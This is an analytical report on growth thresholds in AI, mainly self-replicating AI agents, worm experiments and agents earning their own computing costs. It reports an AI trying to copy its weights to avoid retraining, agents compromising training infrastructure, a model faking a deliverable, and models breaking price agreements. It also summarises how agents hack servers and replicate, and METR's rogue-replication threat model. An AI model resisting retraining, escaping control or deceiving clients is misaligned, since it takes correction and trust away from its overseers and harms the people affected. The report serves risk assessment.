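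Randomising access to AI models would measure x more directly. Some researchers would get the newest model and others an older one, for the same period and on comparable projects. If researchers' output typically varies by about 50 percent from person to person, detecting a 15 percent difference between models one index point apart would take about 175 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. With models four points apart, the threshold corresponds to a difference of about 60 percent, so about a dozen people in each group would be enough. The wider gap gives only the average effect over four points, but a company could repeat the trial with each new generation to see whether the effect per point was rising towards 15 percent.

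Measuring output is the hard part of such a trial. Lines of code and experiments are easy to count, but using them would repeat the mistake of equating more code with more progress. A better measure would be how much each group improved results on a fixed training problem with a fixed computing budget, as in METR's test with the small language model. Even that would favour narrow tasks and miss improvements that pass from one laboratory to another, which can raise the gain of the whole field above that of any single company.

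Safety incidents sometimes create the conditions for a natural experiment. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training and paused some training for two weeks. In August, new security restrictions on its most capable class of models cut that class's computing use by 59 percent in a week, while other models took up about 85 percent of the difference. OpenAI published how its computing use shifted but not how much research progress it lost, which would have given some indication of how much researchers depend on the newest models.

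Companies could also record the loop's generation time, which is the time between an AI system helping to find an improvement and a successor with that improvement joining the research. If the gain is only slightly above one, this time largely determines whether a small lead doubles in months or in years. Companies already have these dates, because they know when they finish training each model and when their own researchers start using it.

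## AI agents that copy themselves onto other machines

Copies of an AI agent are easier to count than improvements in AI research, because each copy is either running or not, and their growth threshold is simpler. The population keeps growing after people stop launching new copies if the reproduction number, the average number of copies each agent makes before it disappears, is above one. Several teams have now shown that agents can install working copies of AI models on other machines. This ability alone does not put the reproduction number above one, because copies also disappear. If half of all agents make one copy before someone shuts them down and the rest make none, the reproduction number is 0.5 and the population dies out, even though many agents copied themselves successfully.

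### Additions and losses

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) apply a standard model of animal populations to AI. They count only active systems that can help add more, so moving a model's files to a new computer doesn't increase the population until the model runs there and can take part in the next attempt. A new member need not be an exact copy. The agents might start a different model that anyone can download, or recruit an agent that is already running.

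Suppose first that the agents work separately. In each interval, every one of the N agents makes one attempt to add more, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ (kappa) agents on average. Over the same interval the population loses a fraction μ (mu) of its members, because owners find them, budgets run out or stolen access stops working. The population gains κqN agents and loses μN, so it grows only if

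q > μ/κ.

If the population loses 30 percent of its members per interval and each success adds two copies, the threshold for q, the fraction of agents that succeed per interval, is 0.3/2, or 0.15. Out of 1,000 agents, 150 succeed and add 300, which replaces the 300 lost. With q = 0.2 the agents add 400 and the population rises to 1,100, and with q = 0.1 they add 200 and it falls to 900.

An agent with a 30 percent chance of removal in each interval (μ = 0.3) lasts 3.3 intervals on average and adds κq agents in each. Its reproduction number, the average number of copies it makes before removal, is therefore κq/μ, which is 1.33 for q = 0.2 and 0.67 for q = 0.1. This number doesn't depend on the size of the population, so a million agents with q = 0.1 shrink at the same percentage rate as ten. If κ is no larger than μ, the population cannot grow even if every attempt succeeds.

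If the machines' owners removed 60 percent of copies per interval instead of 30 percent, the threshold would double to 0.30 and agents with q = 0.2 would start to die out. A test of how often an agent manages to copy itself measures only q, not how quickly owners remove the copies.

### A threshold in the number of agents

Population size starts to matter when agents work together. In Crawley and Tanaka's second version of the model, all N agents make one shared attempt, dividing the work and pooling what they learn. If they succeed, the population can add κ agents for each existing member. The chance of success, p, now rises with N, but it still has to exceed μ/κ for the population to grow. A small population can therefore shrink while a large population of identical agents grows.

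In some species, a population that falls below a critical size dies out because its members can no longer help each other enough. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

To work out how p rises with N, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of depth costs several times as much work as the last and solves a fixed share of the cases that are still unsolved. Every doubling of the population then cuts the chance of failure by the same percentage:

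1 − p = (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−c).

Here p₀ is the success rate that testers have measured for a group of N₀ agents, and c is the strength of collaboration. Setting p equal to μ/κ gives the critical population:

N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/c).

In the main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10 percent of the time but need 20 percent to sustain their population. With c = 0.035, each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent of its value, but a population of 463 would still reach the threshold. The laboratory might conclude from its test that the model is safe, although 500 copies of it would multiply.

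The critical population is very sensitive to the assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time. The first row and the last three are results from Crawley and Tanaka, and the others follow from their formula.

| Version of the example | Population needed for growth |
|---|---|
| Main example | 463 |
| Weaker collaboration (c = 0.025) | about 1,780 |
| Stronger collaboration (c = 0.069) | about 90 |
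| 16 agents succeed 15 percent of the time | about 90 |
| Useful work grows more slowly than the population | 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off in large groups | 550 |
| Very large groups get in their own way | between 761 and 2,610 |

Crawley and Tanaka obtained the values 0.025 and 0.069 by fitting the formula to published OpenAI results on a cybersecurity test. These are the lowest and highest values from their fits, so the threshold varies twentyfold even within that one test. Each fit uses groups of only 1, 4 and 16 agents, and the test does not involve adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check and warn against extrapolating from them. They also note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem, but has published group results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for up to 16 agents.

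The model leaves out some things that would hold a large population back. It keeps the loss rate constant, although a large population might be easier to notice, and assumes that computers to run on never become scarce. It also describes only the average outcome, although a shared attempt succeeds or fails for all copies at once. Suppose the population loses 20 percent of its copies in every interval, and one time in five an attempt succeeds and adds as many copies as there were at the start of the interval. The population holds steady on average, but in a typical run of five intervals it has one success and four failures and ends up about 26 percent smaller. A population exactly at the calculated threshold would therefore usually shrink, but occasionally grow a great deal.

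Crawley and Tanaka recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually in a controlled setting, measure how the success rate changes, and estimate the critical population again for each new model. Fermi's team did something similar when it added layers to the pile and kept redrawing the curve, but testing agents would take far more measurements. In the main example, moving from 16 agents to 32 raises the success rate from 10 to only 12.2 percent, and a laboratory would need about 3,300 runs at each size to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. Comparing 16 agents with 128 would take about 450 runs at each size, but larger groups bring the experiment closer to the threshold.

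### What tests of copying have measured

The first systematic tests covered the steps of replication separately. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published *RepliBench*, a set of 20 task families covering four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting them to run on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access without being shut down. In the population model, the first three abilities affect additions and the fourth affects losses.

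The best of seven models scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. A task counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. This is generous, since a model with a 7 percent chance of success on each try would pass about half the time. Models did well at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but struggled to set up copies that kept running, and failed completely at a simulated identity check. UK AISI concludes that a model that cannot do all the steps probably cannot replicate, but a model that can do each step separately may still fail to put them together.

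The institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to its December 2025 report on trends in AI. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, cite that figure in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) and test the whole process. They told agents to break into a server with one deliberate weakness and set up a working AI model on it. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part.

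| Model | Released | Successes / runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 / 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 / 36 | 33% |

The rise from 6 to 81 percent in less than a year is too large to be chance, even with so few runs. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed a smaller model from the Qwen series, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Qwen models could also copy themselves, and one that fits on a single specialised AI chip succeeded in 33 percent of its runs.

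Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, so the later improvement came almost entirely from moving the files and getting the model to run. Success rates on tasks with many steps tend to rise suddenly. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 75 percent of the time, it completes the whole task about 6 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it completes the task 82 percent of the time. A developer who watched only the final result would see almost no progress for a long time, then a rapid rise. Models improved at replication as Anthropic and OpenAI were dropping it from the abilities that trigger safeguards under their own rules.

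#### From a success rate to a reproduction number

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. One of the larger Qwen models succeeded in 19 percent of runs on the first server. Its copies then succeeded in 9 percent of runs on a second server, and copies restored from successful second-stage runs succeeded in 6 percent on a third. The servers had different weaknesses, so the decline may be due more to the servers than to the copies. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three stages.

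The team also gave a smaller Qwen model one instruction, and it spread across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further human help. The team then stopped it. This shows that a copy can go on to copy itself, which is necessary for a reproduction number above one. The run could not show that the number was above one, because each copy had only one next target and so could make at most one more copy.

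An agent in the wild could try to copy itself many times. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a security firm's estimate that the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder. If a copy survived for ten days on average and made one attempt an hour, it would make 240 attempts. It would add about 14 copies at a success rate of 6 percent, and about 190 at 81 percent. Both totals are unrealistic, because the agent would have to find a new and equally weak server every hour with enough computing power to run the model. Even at a success rate of 81 percent, the reproduction number falls below one if fewer than about one attempt in 190 reaches a suitable machine. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild, but they did not test this.

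### The Toronto worm experiment

A computer worm is a program that spreads from one machine to another without human help. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built around a freely available AI model and released in an isolated test network. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, explains in a Q&A on its site, cleverhans, that it wanted to test whether small models anyone can download are too weak to be a serious threat, as many people in the policy debate had assumed. Unlike in the Palisade test, many copies could work at the same time and choose among many targets.

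The team ran the experiment 15 times. Each run lasted seven days and started with one agent in a network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for servers, office computers and small connected devices. On average, the worm installed itself on 20.4 machines, or 62 percent of the network. The family tree of copies was 5.1 generations deep on average and reached a maximum of 7 in two runs.

These two averages give a rough reproduction number. If every copy adds R more and then stops, the first agent leads to R copies in the first generation, R² in the second, and so on. After five generations the total is

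R + R² + R³ + R⁴ + R⁵.

A total of 20.4 over five generations implies a reproduction number R of about 1.5, since R + R² + R³ + R⁴ + R⁵ is 19.8 when R = 1.5 and 20.3 when R = 1.51. The same total would imply an R of about 1.8 over four generations, or about 1.4 over six.

The chain-size formula for outbreaks that die out gives 0.95 for the same runs, but it always gives a value below one. The figure of 1.5 describes the early spread better, but it relies on the assumption that every generation multiplied by the same factor.

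The number of machines infected by the worm rose in a roughly straight line at first and then slowed, whereas a constant reproduction number of 1.5 would have produced accelerating growth. One likely reason is that the copies did not add computing power. The team did all 15 runs in parallel on 30 specialised AI chips, so the AI model could handle about ten requests at once from each network, however many copies were making them. Guan and colleagues note that this setup probably made the spread look faster than it would be for a worm that started with a single capable machine.

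In a separate test, the worm set up its own AI model on a new machine in 69 percent of 32 attempts. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with suitable chips, so a typical run would have produced perhaps two or three copies that could run independently, with the rest relying on them. For a worm that has to supply its own computing power, the reproduction number of these independent copies matters more than the total.

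### Why the result does not carry over to real networks

The team planted at least one weakness in every machine in the Toronto network, and the worm could reach every machine from every other. Real networks mix weak machines with well-protected ones and often block connections between machines. If the reproduction number is 1.5 when every machine is weak, and a copy spends as much time on a protected machine as on a weak one, the reproduction number falls to 1 when a third of the machines are protected and to 0.15 when nine in ten are.

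The network was also small. By the end of an average run, about 13 machines were left, mostly the difficult ones. Across all the machines, attack success rates ranged from 100 percent for the easiest to about 2 percent for the hardest. A worm on the internet would have far more targets but would also have to search for them.

Most importantly, nobody was removing copies, and in Crawley and Tanaka's condition any agent with some chance of success can grow if it never loses members. Averaged over the week, the worm's population doubled every 1.6 days. Defenders would have cancelled that growth by removing each copy after a little over two days on average. The median company takes ten days just to detect an intruder, but that estimate covers human attackers, who usually try to hide. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no ability to hide, and its activity followed consistent patterns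 that monitoring software could look for.

An accident during the experiments shows how hard it can be to control a population by deleting its members. In one run, which the averages leave out, the team had mistakenly left the network's administrative passwords in the worm's files. The agents found the passwords, shared them and spread very quickly. The researchers thought they had stopped every copy, but they missed one, and the population grew back. Deleting copies had reduced the population without lowering the reproduction number, because the survivor still had the passwords. If the agents' success had depended on how many of them worked together, as in Crawley and Tanaka's second version, the same mass deletion could have pushed the population below its critical size, and the last copy would probably have died out.

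#### What security specialists doubt

After the Palisade study, Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported that outside experts found the results less dramatic than they sounded. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves, given them the tools and directed them at deliberately vulnerable systems.

Air and colleagues accept most of this. Each of their servers had one simple weakness and lacked the layers of protection real servers have, and few servers on the internet have the chips to run such models. They reply that AI is separately getting better at breaking into systems, that capable models are getting smaller, and that more machines have suitable chips every year. They also did not tune the models or the surrounding software for the task, so the success rates could be higher.

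Researchers separate the ability to replicate from the tendency to try. UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. In one experiment, however, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents which said that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. The reproduction number should include the tendency to try, because a copy that refuses to replicate makes no further copies. The third stage of Palisade's chain succeeded in about 6 percent of runs when refusals were excluded, but in only about 1 percent when they were counted. However, someone who released a worm on purpose could first train a downloadable model not to refuse.

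Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, raise a different doubt in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round, about what stops less skilled people from releasing worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017. The respondents and the two researchers broadly agreed that the hardest part by far is finding a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm take control without any action by the user. Both 2017 worms used flaws that the US National Security Agency had discovered and a hacker group had leaked. If finding such a flaw is the hardest part, the Palisade and Toronto tests focused on the easier steps.

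Guan and colleagues dispute the premise, arguing that most real attacks use known flaws, weak settings and outdated software, and that their worm needed nothing more. An older worm depends on one or a few flaws, so its reproduction number falls below one once enough people install a patch. An AI worm looks for whatever weakness each machine has, so a patch closes only one of its routes. The two positions differ on how many connected machines have a weakness that a modest AI model can find and use, which neither study measured.

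The survey is also somewhat out of date. Halstead and Righetti finished collecting answers in January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved much better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. The median expert expected AI to let moderately skilled hackers carry out such powerful attacks in 2031, and the median forecaster expected this in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now say both dates appear conservative.

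#### Small models on household devices

Two of the doubts rest on the shortage of computers that can run a capable AI model. Research from Anthropic in October 2026 suggests this shortage may not last. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got itself or another model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.

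Models of up to 30 billion parameters could already complete many of the separate steps of replication, but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. GLM-5.2, which is larger, completed the entire process in simplified tests, as did stronger models. Anthropic had removed some security steps from these tests (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and think that small models able to replicate on such devices could follow soon after.

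Their forecast concerns agents' ability to copy themselves, and the reproduction number would still depend on how many devices are open to attack and how long the copies last. Household devices look more dangerous than company servers on both counts, because there are many of them and few people would notice their television box doing something unusual. Zhou and Freeman also point out that nobody could stop a population of copies on these devices by shutting down one central point.

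Each copy would take a long time to make another, so the population would take days to double. If it doubled every four days, it would take about 80 days to grow from one device to a million. If that rate leaves out removals, manufacturers and owners could halt the growth by clearing each infected device within about six days on average. Automatic updates might clear devices that quickly, but devices that their makers no longer support would not be cleared in time. The owner of a hijacked machine can also switch it off, whereas agents that paid for their own computing could rent machines and would lose them only when the money ran out.

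## AI agents that earn the cost of their own computing

One argument is that AI agents cross a threshold once they can pay for their own computing. An agent that takes freelance jobs and earns more than it spends can keep running after its creator stops paying. It can use the surplus to start a copy and give it notes on which jobs paid well and which mistakes wasted money. Copies that earn more can make more copies of themselves, while others run out of money, so the population gets better at making money even if nobody trains a better model.

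A single agent can keep going if it earns more than it spends, but the population may still not grow, because some of the surplus has to replace copies that disappear.

### Break-even and replacement

Suppose an agent costs $2 an hour to run and $500 to set up, including its accounts and the losses on its first jobs. Every hour, 0.2 percent of copies disappear, perhaps because a freelance platform bans them or a payment company freezes their money. The average copy then lasts 500 hours, or about three weeks.

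Each agent breaks even at $2 an hour. But a population of 1,000 loses two copies an hour, and replacing them costs $1,000, or $1 per agent. The population therefore grows only if agents earn more than $3 an hour. In general, if an agent earns E an hour, costs c an hour to run and S to set up, and a fraction μ of copies disappears each hour, the reproduction number is

R = (E − c)/(μS).

In the example μS is $1 an hour, so R equals the hourly surplus in dollars.

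| Earnings per hour | Reproduction number | 1,000 agents after 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 0 | about 140 |
| $2.50 | 0.5 | about 370 |
| $3.00 | 1 | 1,000 |
| $3.50 | 1.5 | about 2,700 |
| $4.00 | 2 | about 7,400 |

When agents earn $2.50 an hour, each one is profitable, but the population still dies out. The gap between breaking even and growing depends on the setup cost and the loss rate. If setup cost only $50, growth would start at $2.10, almost the same as break-even. If the setup cost stayed the same but 2 percent of copies disappeared each hour instead of 0.2 percent, growth would start at $12. Copying software costs almost nothing, so most of the setup cost probably comes from things that are harder to copy, such as a verified identity, a bank account and a record of satisfied customers.

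The formula also assumes that the agents pool their money. If each agent saves separately and its savings are lost when it stops running, many will stop before they can afford a copy. An agent earning $3 an hour needs 500 hours to save the $500 for a copy, and only 37 percent last that long. A few last long enough to buy several copies, but the average is still only about 0.58 copies per agent, so the growth threshold rises from $3 to about $3.44 an hour.

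A shrinking population of copies could still improve through selection. If some copies earn $2.50 an hour and others $2.75, both groups shrink, but the ratio of higher earners to lower earners doubles about every 58 days. The population might cross the threshold if a copy found a much better way to earn money before the last ones disappeared.

### Competition among copies

Earnings per agent will probably fall as copies multiply. Suppose customers spend $30,000 an hour on the kind of work these agents do, and the agents share it equally. With 5,000 agents, each earns $6 an hour and the reproduction number is 4. With 10,000, each earns $3 and the reproduction number is 1. If another 3,000 arrive, earnings fall to $2.31 and the population shrinks back towards 10,000. Up to 15,000 agents could break even, but growth stops at 10,000, where each agent spends its whole surplus of $1 an hour on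 replacing itself.

If cheaper computing halves the running cost to $1, the population grows to 15,000 and levels off there, again with a gain of one. To keep growing, the agents would need to find new customers or new kinds of work.

Independent agents would struggle to compete with companies that run their own agents. Suppose a company uses the same model but loses only 0.02 percent of its agents an hour because it operates openly. Replacing them costs 10 cents per agent-hour, so the company can grow if each agent earns more than $2.10 an hour. If it sets its price so that each agent earns $2.50 an hour, independent agents that match that price will die out. Independent agents would have a better chance in work that companies cannot or will not do, which is one reason discussions of them often bring up crime.

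Agents could also try to keep prices up by agreement. The start-up Andon Labs tests how well AI can run businesses. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model manages a vending machine for a year. In one version, three models ran competing machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). Thousands of copies would have the same incentive to break any price agreement, although identical copies with a shared goal might find it easier to keep to one.

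### Freelance projects

The best evidence on what agents could earn from ordinary work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had completed, such as animated advertisements, architectural drawings and data analysis. The projects took an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, with a median cost of $200. An AI agent received the same instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

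In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

If an agent attempted every project and received the professional's fee whenever it passed, it would earn an average of roughly $633 times its pass rate per attempt. This assumes that the agent does equally well on cheap and expensive projects, which is plausible because the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects took people longer. The center also capped spending on each project, but most attempts stayed below the cap.

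| Model | Pass rate | Average income per attempt | Spending cap per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

At a 41.3 percent pass rate, the average income would be $261 per attempt, which would cover even the $150 cap. This is the strongest sign so far that agents might break even on such work. But a few expensive projects raise the average. At the same pass rate, $200 projects would bring in only $83 per attempt.

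The calculation also leaves out much of a freelancer's work. The agents in the test did not have to find clients, negotiate or answer questions, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed human interaction. If an agent won one bid in 20 and each bid cost $2 in computing, finding a job would cost $40. The income per attempt also depends on clients paying for good work and ignoring the rest, but a freelancer who disappointed three clients in five would soon have trouble finding new ones.

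Agents can't reliably deliver only their good work, because they are poor judges of its quality. The Center for AI Safety built an AI evaluator and tuned it on older models. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent, so at best about a third of the projects it approved were acceptable. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D, and an evaluator could catch this only by opening the 3D file.

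For similar reasons, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. But an agent can earn $3 an hour without matching an employee if it finds enough customers for the things it does well.

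Prices would not stay at human levels either. Mazeika and colleagues propose measuring customers' potential savings by autoflation, the percentage by which the cost of all 240 projects would fall if customers always chose the cheapest person or AI able to do the work. If many agents compete for the same projects, most of the gain from cheap AI work goes to customers, leaving agents much less surplus to pay for copies.

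### Shops and simulated businesses

Running a business tests more of the loop, because the agent has to find customers and decide what to spend. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools for tracking stock and a rule that the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer. In that phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

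However, the shop sold mostly to Anthropic's own staff, and people stocked the shelves, approved every purchase and got the agent out of bad deals. In one case, people stopped a contract to sell onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents needed a great deal of human support. In its account of the profits, it does not mention the cost of running the models, which sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night.

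Agents make higher profits in simulated businesses. In the second version of Vending-Bench, which includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism. In the August 2026 competition between three models, Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average balance of $11,182 after a simulated year. Even if all of that were profit, it would be about $31 a day, so a small cost missing from the simulation could use up most of it.

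Andon Labs has also tried having AI agents run real shops. It gave Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini model, about $21,000 to open a café in Stockholm in April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported in May that the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Some of the spending was the one-off cost of opening, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. It sometimes failed to order bread.

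By November the café was well past those opening costs but still losing money. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in. Mona would therefore have made no profit on those days even if the coffee, rent and staff had been free.

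Andon Labs's San Francisco shop, run by an agent called Luna, has done little better. SFGate, a local news site, visited in September and found that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). These shops need human staff and a physical location, so they are a hard test for an agent whose main strength is working on a computer.

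The newest trial removed that handicap. Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a way to take payments and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing. At that rate, each business's $1,000 would last about five weeks.

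Three days is too short to judge a new business, since most human founders would also have lost money by then. The rules also banned contacting strangers to sell to them, a common way to find first customers. Still, this trial is the closest to the argument about self-sustaining agents, because the models started with a little money and had to support themselves. It suggests that finding customers is currently harder for them than making something to sell.

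### METR's estimate of a rogue population

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, METR examined how large a population of uncontrolled AI agents could become. The agents would earn money, buy computing, copy themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. Because they might ignore the law, METR considered criminal income. It estimated that taking about 5 percent of the revenue from one existing type of online fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR found no decisive barrier to the agents buying computing with this money, or to their numbers reaching the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people.

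The lower end of that range fits the revenue estimate more easily. At $2 an hour, $300 million a year would keep about 17,000 agents running around the clock. If they also had to replace lost copies, as in the $3 example, it would support about 11,000. Supporting a million would require the cost per agent to fall to about 3 cents an hour. That would take about three and a half years if the cost fell 3.2-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli found for running models at a fixed level of performance. Fraud would probably become less profitable in that time, because banks and rival criminals would have cheaper AI too.

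METR nevertheless made rogue replication a lower priority for separate testing. People with access to equally capable AI could probably do similar harm at about the same time, so a rogue population might add little danger. General tests of whether agents can complete long tasks also cover many of the abilities such a population would need. These are reasonable grounds for the lower priority, but general tests do not measure earnings or loss rates, which determine whether a population would grow.

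Debate since then has centred on whether agents can stay reliable for long enough and find enough computing. Suppose setting up a working business takes a skilled person 160 hours, and an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a 27-hour task, the highest figure in METR's November 2026 tests. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour, the agent succeeds about 1.6 percent of the time. If the risk falls as the work goes on, as some analyses of METR's data suggest, it could succeed about 9 percent of the time. At that rate, ten attempts would give a 61 percent chance of at least one success, so an agent that usually fails could still set up a business if somebody paid for enough attempts.

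A shortage of chips could also limit the population. If only very large models can earn enough to cover their computing costs, the agents must rent expensive chips and outbid companies for them. Zhou and Freeman's finding that small models can run on cheap household devices weakens this argument. But no one has yet shown that those models can earn money, and a model small enough for a television box may be too weak to win customers from agents running on better hardware.

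### Measuring the approach to the threshold

Earnings per dollar of computing could show how close agents are to sustaining themselves. This ratio is revenue minus all costs other than computing, divided by the computing bill. An agent breaks even when the ratio is 1. In the $2-an-hour example, the population starts to grow when the ratio passes 1.5, because each agent must earn $3.

Unpaid human help can make the ratio look much too high. Suppose an AI-run shop takes in $1,000 a week, spends $600 on goods and uses $150 of computing. Its ratio appears to be about 2.7, well above both thresholds. If people also spend ten unpaid hours a week stocking shelves and correcting mistakes, counting that work at $20 an hour lowers the ratio to 1.3. The shop still covers its computing costs, but agents like it could not multiply at the loss rate in the example. With 20 hours of help, the ratio is zero.

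Supervision may be the largest hidden cost of using AI agents for office work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. For someone who earns $50 an hour and supervises six agents, that much reading would add about $4 to the cost of each agent-hour, twice the computing cost in the example. Employees respond by building tools to monitor the agents and presumably by reading less, which saves money but lets more mistakes through.

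Human help can also be hard to see. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The case also showed that agents struggle to act unless somebody prompts them. Publishing the hours people spend on such reviews and prompts alongside each trial's financial accounts would show how much of an agent's income depends on them.

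Researchers would also need the loss rate and the setup cost, which they could measure by starting agents with new accounts and recording how long each one kept access to its customers and its money. They would need trials with different numbers of agents to measure the effect of competition. Suppose the ratio is 2 with ten agents in the same market and 1.6 with a hundred. If it kept falling by 0.4 with each tenfold increase, it would reach 1.5 at about 180 agents, and the population would stop growing there. A ratio that hardly changed between ten agents and a hundred would be much more worrying, because it would mean the market had room for many more agents.

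## Revenue that pays for more computing, in one company and in the whole economy

AI companies run the same loop as the freelancing agents, with far more money. A company buys computing, trains a model, sells access to it and can spend the revenue on more computing. Its break-even date depends partly on how fast it decides to grow.

### How the pace of growth sets break-even

*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, by Dubach, retells an example that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Stripe co-founder John Collison in 2025. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023. In 2024 it earns $200 million from that model and spends $1 billion training a successor. The first model earned twice what it cost, but the company lost $800 million in 2024 because that revenue covered only a fifth of the successor's cost.

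The table extends the example by a year and adds two slower companies. In every row, each model earns twice its training cost in the following year.

| Each model costs | Balance in 2023 | Balance in 2024 | Balance in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | −$100 million | +$50 million | +$75 million |
| 2 times the last | −$100 million | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times the last | −$100 million | −$800 million | −$8 billion |

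The company in the last row earns back two dollars for each dollar it spends on training, even though it looks far from sustaining itself. If that return held at any size, it could double its training budget every year without investors. It could also have broken even in 2024 by choosing a smaller successor model. Break-even is therefore a weak candidate for a natural threshold, because managers can move a company across it by changing a budget, whereas a reactor's gain depends on its fuel and how the builders arrange it.

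The return on each dollar can also change, though less easily. Dubach notes that if a leading company stops training new models, freely available ones will catch up and offer similar abilities at much lower cost. Suppose a leading model earns twice its training cost, and a model one generation behind earns half of its own. A company that doubles its budget while its rivals multiply theirs by ten would fall a generation behind, and its gain would drop from 2 to 0.5. Running costs also reduce the return. If half of the $200 million went on serving customers, the first model would only recover its training cost, leaving nothing extra for a bigger successor.

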